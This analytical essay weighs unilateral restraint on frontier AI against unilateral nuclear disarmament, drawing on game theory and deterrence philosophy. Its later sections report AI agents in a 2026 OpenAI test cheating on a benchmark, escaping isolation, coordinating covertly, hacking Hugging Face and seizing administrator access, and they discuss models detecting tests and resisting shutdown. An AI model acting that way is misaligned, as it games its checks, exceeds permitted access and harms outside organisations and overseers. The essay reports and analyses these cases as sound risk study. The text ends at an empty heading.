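# Weapons that threaten a rival and technology that threatens its own builder: does the difference make unilateral restraint on AI more rational than unilateral nuclear disarmament?

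## The comparison and the argument built on it

Unilateral nuclear disarmament means that a state gives up its nuclear weapons without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Peace movements have called for it since the 1950s, especially in Britain, where the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament adopted it as its cause. The standard objection is that a state without nuclear weapons is at the mercy of a rival that has kept them.

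A similar proposal for artificial intelligence asks a company or state at the frontier to stop developing more capable systems, or to slow down, whatever its competitors do. One version is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The essayist Scott Alexander argued against it in the autumn of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to carry on. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field.

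Opponents of a pause in AI development have compared it to unilateral nuclear disarmament. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that "unilateral disarmament does not work" because cyberattacks are already common and no sane leader would give up advanced security tools in the hope that others would punish an attacker. The AI in that passage is a hacking tool that one country uses against another, and comparing such a tool with a warhead is fair enough. But the people who want AI developers to stop are mostly worried that the technology threatens its own builders.

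### Five premises

Their argument starts from who gets hurt. It runs as follows:

1. A nuclear arsenal mainly endangers the rival.
2. Advanced AI endangers its own builder too.
3. A danger to the builder makes building less attractive to it.
4. The gains from AI do not outweigh that danger.
5. Holding back alone reduces the danger to the one who holds back.

Therefore unilateral restraint is more rational for AI than for nuclear weapons.

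In this argument, an act is "rational" for a state or company if it serves that actor's own interest, so the conclusion does not depend on anyone caring about humanity.

The first two premises contrast a rival-directed danger, which is the harm a weapon does to an adversary when it works as intended, with a shared hazard, which falls on the builder, rivals and bystanders, no matter who built the technology. The shared hazard here is loss of control over superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer correct or stop it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, draws this contrast explicitly. According to the essay, a warhead mainly harms the adversary, and the developer's own risk lies in how the adversary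 responds, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens them both. The essay draws on *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic paper by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), which calls loss of control a "public cost" for this reason.

Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveys of AI experts, had already argued in TIME in 2023 that this danger changes the incentive to race. In a classic arms race, one party could at least in theory get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move. Grace (2026) makes the same point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, writing that going fast is not clearly good, "even selfishly". This is premise 3, and taken by itself it is hard to deny, since harm to the builder is a reason for the builder not to build. How strong that reason is remains a separate question.

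Premise 4 is about that strength, and even sympathetic writers are careful with it. The hazard has to be weighed against the prize, which is whatever military power or wealth the first successful builder gains over a rival. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven argues only that pausing would serve the major powers better under some conditions. It reads current investment and rhetoric as signs that their governments still think the prize outweighs the hazard. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues more bleakly that states will race even when catastrophe is probable, because defeat and the loss of sovereignty look worse to them. The answer may also depend on who is weighing the two. Grace pointed out in TIME that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal. Premise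 4 could therefore be true for a country but false for the company inside it that makes the decision.

The conclusion depends completely on premise 5, which gets the least attention. If a rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the state that held back suffers along with everyone else. So premises 1 to 4 could all be true and holding back alone might still add very little safety. Unlike an argument for stopping alone, an argument for a moratorium that binds both sides does not need premise 5, since nobody builds under such a moratorium.

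### Building, keeping, using, giving up

The comparison tends to treat several different acts as one. A state can build a nuclear arsenal, keep it, use it, give it up, or decline to build the next generation of weapons. Unilateral disarmament means giving up weapons the state already has, whereas under the AI proposals a developer would decline to build the next, more capable system. A company that pauses can still sell its existing models. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which the company moves its staff from capability research to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

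The closer nuclear counterpart to restraint on AI would be a nuclear-armed state deciding against a new type of warhead, or a state without nuclear weapons deciding not to build them. Either is a smaller step than disarming. Some of the intuition that restraint on AI is more reasonable may therefore come from comparing a small step with a large one, rather than from whom the technology endangers. A fair test has to compare the same kind of act in both cases.

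A critic of AI safety raises a second complication. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who observes that a state can build nuclear weapons and never use them. Deterrence depends on this gap between building and use. If the safety advocates are right, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, leaves no such gap: "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." Ash infers that deterrence cannot work for AI, because a side that has refrained from building it has nothing to fire back with when the other side switches its system on.

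The observation supports that inference, and it also supports premise 2. An arsenal in storage does most of its harm only after a further event such as a launch or an accident. If making a superintelligence amounts to firing it, the builder runs the risk as soon as it succeeds. The same feature makes building more dangerous to the builder and makes holding back more dangerous against a rival whose system works. But building and firing are less alike than Ash's sentence suggests, because developers can train a model and keep it from the public, or run it in isolation. People dispute whether isolation would hold a superintelligence, and anyone confident that it would has grounds to reject premise 2.

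### Kinds of restraint

Restraint is unilateral when one side holds back whether or not its rival does. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, describes SURA as the wish that AI companies stop now regardless of whether any other company joins them, and objects that trailing companies would catch up. Restraint is mutual when both sides hold back, by treaty or by tacit understanding. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports a pause only if it is a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warns against a delay by the United States alone.

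Conditional restraint lies between the two. One side holds back first and announces that it will resume if the rival does not follow. Irving defends this plan as a conditional or limited unilateral pause, and the complaint against Alexander is that he attacked a cruder plan with no provision for resuming. Both plans are unilateral, but they carry very different risks. A company that stops for a few months and then reassesses risks the ground it loses in that time, whereas one that stops permanently, whatever happens, accepts all the consequences of a rival's success.

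Some proposals combine mutual and unilateral restraint. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as preferring a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and failing that, a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. The second pause would be mutual among those companies but unilateral toward all other companies and countries, so it faces the objections to unilateral restraint with respect to those outsiders.

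### The games

Game theory can describe when holding back is in a side's interest. Two sides each choose to hold back or build, and each receives one of four payoffs. If both hold back, each gets the reward, and if both build, each gets the punishment. If only one builds, it gets the temptation payoff and the other gets the sucker's payoff.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a small example for nuclear weapons. Building an arsenal lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that has one can take 2 from a rival that has none. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Each cell in the table lists the state's payoff first and the rival's second.

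| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State does not build** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **State builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the rival does not build, the state gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If the rival builds, the state gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. The state therefore builds in either case. The rival reasons in the same way, so they end up with −1 each when they could have had 0 each. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, and that Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

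The exact figures matter little. Suppose building lowers a state's payoff by *c*, and an armed state takes *g* from an unarmed one. Building then changes a state's payoff by *g* − *c* in both columns, so it is the better choice whenever *g* is larger than *c*. If *g* were smaller than *c*, going without nuclear weapons would be rational whatever the rival did. The philosophers who debated unilateral disarmament during the Cold War were partly arguing about the size of *g*.

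The table also helps show why it matters whether a state is declining to build or giving up what it has built. The payoffs in the table are for a state deciding whether to build. If that state holds back while its rival builds, it gets −2 instead of −1, a loss of 1. A state with an arsenal has already paid to build it, so, leaving upkeep aside, it chooses between a standoff worth 0 and exposure worth −2. If it disarms alone, it loses 2, twice the loss from not building.

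Using the weapons is a different game, because the same essay assumes that each side could retaliate after an attack, and that striking first would weaken the retaliation without preventing it. If neither side strikes, each gets 0. A side that strikes a rival who held fire gets −2, because the harm from retaliation outweighs the gain from the attack. If both strike, each gets −4, and a side that holds fire while the other strikes gets −5. A state that expects peace therefore prefers peace (0 rather than −2), while a state that expects an attack prefers to strike (−4 rather than −5). This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will wait. If striking did nothing to weaken retaliation, neither side would have reason to strike even when it expected an attack, and the game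 would be a harmony game. The essay adds that no real retaliatory force is that secure.

| Game | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds (or strikes) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Build: temptation beats reward | Build: punishment beats sucker's payoff |
| Stag hunt | Hold back: reward beats temptation | Build: punishment beats sucker's payoff |
| Harmony game | Hold back: reward beats temptation | Hold back: sucker's payoff beats punishment |

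The two nuclear games are connected because a state that disarms alone removes the prospect of retaliation that keeps its rival from striking. The rival no longer faces the −2 that deterred it, and can once again take something from an unarmed state.

Several writers on AI deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and place it in the middle row. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for the United States and China. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) adds the condition that defines a stag hunt, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If they are all right, mutual restraint is stable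 once both sides trust it, but holding back against a rival who builds is still a mistake. Unilateral restraint in the strict sense is rational only in the bottom row, and Roussel and colleagues accordingly compute separate thresholds for pausing when the rival pauses and when the rival races.

The conclusion of the five-premise argument is comparative, however, and restraint on AI could be more rational than nuclear disarmament without being rational. If a state lost half a point by holding back alone on AI and 1 point by holding back alone on nuclear weapons, the conclusion would be true, but the state would still do better to build. The comparison can also go the other way. Suppose the prize in the nuclear table is 20 instead of 2, the cost of building is still 1, and anyone who builds loses another 5 to represent the hazard. A state that holds back while its rival builds then gets −20,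 which is 14 worse than the −6 it would get by building, even on the generous assumption that holding back spares it the hazard altogether.

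## Whom a nuclear arsenal endangers

States build nuclear weapons to frighten other states, so premise 1, that an arsenal mainly endangers the rival, describes their purpose well enough. It is less accurate about who might die because a state owns them, since an arsenal also endangers its owner in several ways. Philosophers and strategists have disagreed for decades about whether a state would be safer if it disarmed unilaterally.

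### What an arsenal does when it works

A nuclear arsenal can deter an attack without being fired. The owner threatens to destroy things its adversary values, and if the threat is credible, the adversary concludes that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. Deterrence requires a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still hit the attacker. It also requires people who are prepared to fire those weapons, and Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, condemns deterrence because such people must be willing to commit mass murder.

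The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to whether it can deter an attack. Fifty missiles on hidden submarines deter an attacker better than a thousand that the attacker could destroy on the ground. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained that Americans were confusing deterrence with matching Soviet bombers and rockets.

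A vulnerable arsenal can even attract an attack. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (Sagan, 2023) notes that Russia and China have secure second-strike forces, while North Korea has only a small, vulnerable one. In a war, the United States therefore has a reason to destroy North Korea's weapons early to limit the damage they could do.

### How it endangers its owner

A state that fires nuclear weapons at a rival whose own arsenal can survive the attack must expect retaliation, which is the most obvious danger. Nobody knows whether the two sides could keep a limited nuclear war limited (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Even an attacker that escaped retaliation might suffer, because smoke from burning cities could dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world, an effect called nuclear winter.

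A nuclear arsenal also makes its owner a target. *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986) argues that deterrence drove both superpowers toward counterforce weapons, which are aimed at the other side's weapons. A missile accurate enough to destroy a silo in retaliation can also destroy one in a first strike, so each side's new missiles threatened the other's ability to retaliate. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to use them early, and its adversary knows this, so the two are in the stag hunt described earlier.

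Both dangers depend on an adversary's decision to launch. The arsenal's owner can influence that decision by making its own weapons hard to destroy, or by not attacking.

False alarms are harder to influence. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. If American leaders had believed the screens and fired, the Soviet Union would probably have retaliated. That retaliation would have done the damage, but deterring Moscow could not have prevented the crisis, because no Soviet decision started it. McMahan thinks a launch on a mistaken warning is the most likely way for a nuclear war to start by accident. A secure second-strike force reduces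 this danger, because a government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to see whether the missiles are real.

A state's nuclear weapons can endanger it even without an enemy. Some people feared that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere, later tests produced fallout, and weapons have been involved in accidents. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence on the way down. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, concluded in a 1969 review that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. A detonation would have devastated part of North Carolina and spread fallout well beyond it, but it would not have destroyed the United States unless someone had mistaken it for an attack and fired back.

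Premise 1 also leaves out people who live in neither the owner's country nor the rival's. According to *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985), the five states then practicing deterrence held about a third of the world's population. The other two thirds bore some of the risk of nuclear war without having nuclear weapons of their own.

### The rival's weapons remain

A state that disarms alone can end its own accidents and mistaken launches, but it cannot dismantle anyone else's missiles. Jervis argues more generally in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, without an international authority to enforce agreements, a policy that would reward everyone if others cooperated may bring disaster if they do not. Gauthier treats disarmament as a prisoner's dilemma in *War and Nuclear Deterrence* and adds the danger that a state will disarm in the mistaken belief that its rival is about to do the same.

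| Danger to the state | What has to happen | If the state disarms alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for its own nuclear attack | The rival decides to fire back | Disappears |
| Preemptive strike on its weapons | The rival decides to fire first | Almost disappears |
| War after its own false alarm | The state fires in error and the rival retaliates | Disappears |
| War after the rival's false alarm | The rival fires in error | Shrinks, since the rival has less to fear |
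| Accident with its own weapons | Equipment or people fail | Disappears once it has dismantled the weapons |
| Deliberate attack or nuclear blackmail | The rival decides to exploit its advantage | Grows |

Five of the six dangers shrink or vanish, but the sixth may outweigh them all. Gauthier writes that a state has to ask how much its deterrent improves its chance of avoiding attack, and how much worse retaliating would be than giving in. Suppose a rival attacks or coerces an unarmed state with probability *p*, causing that state harm *a*. An armed state gets into a nuclear war, including one started by a false alarm, with probability *q* and suffers harm *r*. It also faces an expected harm *e* from accidents with its own weapons. Keeping the arsenal serves the state's interest if *qr* + *e* is less than *pa*, but nobody has good figures for *p* or *q*.

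### Would the disarmer be safer?

The philosopher Douglas Lackey tried to compare these risks in "Missiles and Morals" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, summer 1982). According to Lackey's later summary, the article compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both superpowers fire, with the most likely nuclear attack on a United States that had disarmed alone. Lackey estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If only lives count, deterrence is better only if a one-sided attack after disarmament would be more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence. If an unarmed United States faced a 30% chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 2%. Lackey did not believe that deterrence was that effective.

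This calculation includes everyone's deaths, but a purely self-interested state would count only its own. In a one-sided attack, nearly all the dead would be American. If Americans made up half the dead in a two-sided war, the ratio for the United States alone would be 7.5 instead of 15, and deterrence would pass the test if it kept the chance of war below 4%.

Because those two ratios differ, an arsenal can raise expected deaths worldwide while lowering them for its owner. Lackey (1986), in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, imagines a nation that can cut its chance of suffering a nuclear attack from 90% to 10% by building a "Retaliation Machine" that is sure to strike back. No other method would work as well, the nation never strikes first, and using the machine would not kill many more people than an attack on the nation without one. Lackey writes that many people would consider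 it permissible to build the machine. If we replace the last assumption and say that a war involving the machine kills fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack, expected deaths worldwide rise from 0.9 to 1.5, counting the death toll of a one-sided attack as 1. The nation's own expected deaths still fall from 0.9 to 0.75 if such a war kills 7.5 times as many of its people. A case for unilateral disarmament that rests on total casualties can therefore be correct without giving a selfish state any reason to disarm.

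Russell Hardin ("Unilateral versus Mutual Disarmament") and Gregory Kavka ("Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament") criticized Lackey's argument in the same journal in 1983, and Lackey (1983) replied to both in *Disarmament Revisited*. A self-interested state needs to know only whether disarming alone would make it more or less safe, and there are serious arguments for both answers.

McMahan argues that unilateral disarmament would have reduced the nuclear danger to the United States. The Soviet Union would have had almost no reason for a preemptive strike on a country with no missiles to destroy, and an accidental Soviet launch would not have led to American retaliation and uncontrolled escalation. Disarmament would also have eased the fear and suspicion that McMahan considers the main force pushing the superpowers toward war. The United States could still have defended itself by strengthening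 its conventional forces. An attempt at nuclear blackmail might have provoked it to rearm and frightened other countries into building their own arsenals. Even if the blackmail had succeeded, the Soviet Union would have had to govern a large and hostile population.

Defenders of deterrence reply that unilateral disarmament removes the rival's fear of retaliation. Lackey reports the extreme version of this argument, that nuclear war is very unlikely with deterrence and a Soviet nuclear attack nearly certain without it. There is reason to worry even without going that far, because Japan, the only country attacked with nuclear weapons in war, had none to retaliate with in 1945. Defenders of deterrence can also accept everything McMahan writes about accidents and still prefer mutual disarmament, which would remove the rival's weapons too.

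McMahan concedes that unilateral disarmament would make blackmail and Soviet domination more likely. But he reserves the term "nuclear war" for extensive use and widespread destruction, so a few coercive nuclear strikes don't count. That definition is reasonable for comparing catastrophes, but it makes disarmament look safer than it would be for people in a city that a blackmailer destroyed, and a fair account of the disarmer's interest has to include them.

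Under Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes, someone who can rank the possible disasters and their probabilities but cannot measure them should minimize the chance that any disaster happens. Suppose that deterrence carries a 10% chance of nuclear war and a 2% chance of Soviet domination, and that disarming unilaterally would change these to 2% and 12%. Kavka's principle favors deterrence, because the total chance of disaster is 12% with it and 14% without it. But disarming lowers the chance of war by 8 points and raises the chance of domination by 10, so it does less expected harm if war is more than 1.25 times as bad as domination, and most people would say that war is far worse than that.

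McMahan replies that Kavka's verdict rests on two guesses: that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarming, and that war after disarming is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. Neither is obviously right. But McMahan is also guessing about Soviet intentions when he assumes that disarming would not raise the chance of domination much more than it lowered the chance of war.

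A state can escape some of these dangers without disarming completely. Kenny wanted the United States to scrap its land-based and airborne strategic weapons but keep part of its submarine force. McMahan leaves open whether a minimal deterrent, the smallest arsenal that would still prevent a nuclear attack, might be better than either full disarmament or the existing policy. A rival would gain much less from a first strike against a few secure submarines than against hundreds of missile silos, and blackmailing their owner would still be dangerous. The dangers to the owner are therefore a better argument for a smaller, safer arsenal than for none.

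### Deterrence in the long run

So far the calculation has treated the chance of war as a single number. Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations at the University of Nottingham, considers a state that runs this risk year after year. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), he calls reliance on nuclear weapons a recipe for catastrophe in the long run. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the eventual failure of deterrence as a "statistical near-certainty".

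If the chance of nuclear war in any year is *x*, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) thinks the annual risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. At one in a hundred, the chance of war is about 26% over thirty years, 55% over eighty and 95% over three hundred. The Carnegie Endowment also thinks it is too much to expect deterrence to work without fail for another eighty years.

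The formula assumes that the annual risk stays the same. If it started at 1% and shrank by a twentieth each year, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. Rendall accepts that political or technological change might solve the problem before war comes, but argues that a lasting nuclear peace would require radical changes in international relations. The long-run prediction is therefore sound if the world carries on much as it has, but less certain if it changes.

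Keeping its nuclear weapons for now may still be rational for a government looking after its own citizens. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post about the 2026 article, Rendall writes that deterrence may be a good gamble for people alive today. They get whatever protection it gives against major war, while other countries and later generations bear most of the expected harm. Each generation can make the same calculation until war breaks out. In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall writes that deterrence "buys us a better chance of dying in bed".

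People tolerate nuclear arsenals even when they believe the weapons threaten them personally. In two surveys from 2018 that Rendall cites, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to fifty percent. In mid-2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine, they still named inflation as the country's most serious problem. So even a personal danger that people consider large may do little to change policy if it seems distant and has no easy remedy.

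### How much of premise 1 stands

An arsenal endangers its owner, and over a long enough period it may well contribute to the owner's destruction. The contrast in premise 1 is therefore a matter of degree. How the harm arises is more distinctive. Apart from nuclear winter, an arsenal can destroy its owner's whole country only if an adversary fires, whether in retaliation, in fear or by mistake. Without an adversary, the remaining danger is mostly accidents like the one at Goldsboro, which could have killed a great many people without threatening the nation's survival.

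States facing a nuclear danger often keep nuclear weapons partly because a second-strike force gives the adversary a reason not to fire. The same missiles that make a country a target therefore also discourage others from attacking it. They don't protect against an accident in the owner's own stockpile, where every additional warhead is one more that could go wrong.

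## Whom advanced AI endangers

Premise 2, that advanced AI endangers its own builder too, treats AI as a single danger. People who worry about AI have several dangers in mind, and some of those would mainly hurt a rival. For instance, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) separately from the risk that a model helps someone make biological or chemical weapons. The table sorts the main dangers by who would suffer.

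| Danger | What has to happen | Who suffers | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use against a rival | A government orders an attack | The rival | Firing a warhead |
| Attack on the AI program | A rival tries to stop the program by force | The builder, and both sides if the war spreads | A preemptive strike on missile silos |
| Theft or misuse | An outsider gets hold of a capable system | Whomever the outsider chooses, perhaps the builder | A stolen bomb |
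| Concentration of power | The system works and obeys a few people | The builder's own citizens | None that is close |
| Loss of control | The system pursues unintended aims and its developers cannot stop it | Everyone, including the builder | The fear that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere |

AI that a government uses against an enemy is a weapon like any other. If it shuts down the enemy's power grid, it harms its intended target, and the builder is endangered by the enemy's response, which could come early. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence threatened to undo nuclear deterrence, China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centers and chip factories before the United States finished building it. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to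 imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think the risk would rise if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In either case, the builder is in danger because an adversary may decide to strike, as is the owner of missile silos.

Theft and misuse are harder to classify as a threat to the builder or to its rivals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including some that anyone can download, will soon match the hacking ability of the company's own, and that people may use them for deliberate attacks. The builder is not immune, since criminals can use an American model against American hospitals, and a pathogen designed with AI would cross borders. Safeguards against misuse can also fail without the developer noticing. A commentary called *Anthropic's August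 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. The danger is therefore partly shared, but it depends on a person who wants to do harm, which leaves some room for policing and deterrence.

Concentration of power is a danger even when the technology works. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign powers would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home, and that a race makes this danger worse because the project would have to be fast and secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to win the race partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

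Whether this endangers "the builder" depends on who the builder is. Citizens and legislators would lose, but the few people in command of the system would gain. For them it is part of the reward for winning the race, and they may also be the people who decide whether to race.

Only loss of control fully fits the definition of a shared hazard. People who call AI a weapon and people who call it a threat to all humanity can both be right, because they are talking about different dangers. The contrast with nuclear weapons depends on how likely and how serious loss of control is.

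### Why the builder meets it first

An ordinary machine is dangerous when it malfunctions, but the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven points out that a superintelligence might be unsafe even if it works exactly as designed, because making it intelligent does not guarantee that it has the right objectives.

The problem begins in training, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a system for behavior that a grader approves of. The grader can see what the system does but mostly cannot see why. Suppose two systems have learned to write secure software, but one aims to make the software secure and the other aims to pass the next check. As long as the checks are thorough, both write the same code and get the same scores. Their behavior differs only when nobody is checking or when the second system can tamper with the check. More testing may not reveal the difference, because, as Rendall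 and colleagues note, the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior accordingly.

The builder of a new AI system is usually the first to use it for real work, on the builder's own software and research. A system with a hidden aim would therefore have access to valuable machines before any customer had seen it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at the risks from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.) Anthropic's risk report treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from internal use.

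The danger is supposed to spread from there to everyone. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would defeat almost any aim it had. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. It could harm people without hating them, by using resources they need. These steps are much more speculative than the point about training, and most of the dispute over premise 2 is about them.

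Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely all this is. They are arguing against people who want to race because they think superintelligence would defeat a superpower's armed forces. If a system can do that, losing control of it threatens the survival of the state that built it. They add that only an extremely rapid jump in capability would give one state such an advantage, and that the theoretical risk of losing control is highest during such a jump. This is a good argument against those opponents because it shows, on their own assumptions, how bad losing control would be.

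In April 2026, Grace compared AI builders to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates, determined to do it before their enemies get one. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the other cities' haste is a poor reason for a city to bring in the biggest horse. Grace uses the comparison to separate two questions that people confuse: whether developers are racing, which they plainly are, and whether racing is in their interest. Developers can compete hard even if winning would not benefit them.

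The image of the Trojan horse captures the uncertainty about what is inside, and the fact that the builder of advanced AI brings the danger home. But it is misleading in an important way. A city that leaves the horse outside its walls is safe from the soldiers in it, whereas a state that chooses not to build advanced AI can still be ruined by a neighbor's.

### The July 2026 incident

Until recently, evidence of AI systems acting against their developers came mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. In July 2026, AI agents did so on a modest scale at OpenAI. The company was testing its models' hacking ability in computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI, the agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.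 Between 13 and 19 July they also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained full administrator access to a computing cluster. A security alert on 19 July led the company to start shutting the tests down.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They did not investigate the later break-in at OpenAI, so the evidence for it is the company's own account.

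The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents stuck on those tasks looked for a way to cheat, and they soon worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

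Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Yet over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. They also collected passwords and administrator rights while pursuing a better test score. Theorists had long argued that an AI system with almost any goal would find power and resources useful, and the agents' behavior fits that argument. The incident also weakens the hope that developers can keep a dangerous system isolated. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and models well short of superintelligence still escaped it.

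Still, OpenAI could stop the agents once it noticed them, so this was not a full loss of control. The company had also run the tests without many of the safeguards it gives customers. It later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer, and that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part. A skeptic can reasonably see the incident as a damaging security lapse of a kind that better engineering will prevent. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level at which real loss of control was possible.

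OpenAI and Hugging Face were both harmed, but unevenly. OpenAI had to pause some training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but the agents got into its servers and took some private data. In other recent cases, outsiders seem to have borne most of the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations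 in nine of 43 runs.

A company whose misbehaving systems mostly hurt other people has less reason to be careful than premise 2 suggests. The premise is more plausible for a catastrophe large enough to harm everyone, though nobody has observed one.

### How low is "low"?

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior. If it had missed such misalignment, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends more on the misalignment being absent than on Anthropic's ability to contain it. Anthropic also acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than it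 believed, and that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grew.

METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

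If today's models are safe because their ability is limited, as that reason for agreeing implies, their good record is weak evidence for anyone deciding whether to build a more capable one. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research and for which METR had fuller access. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) had similarly considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

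### What researchers estimate

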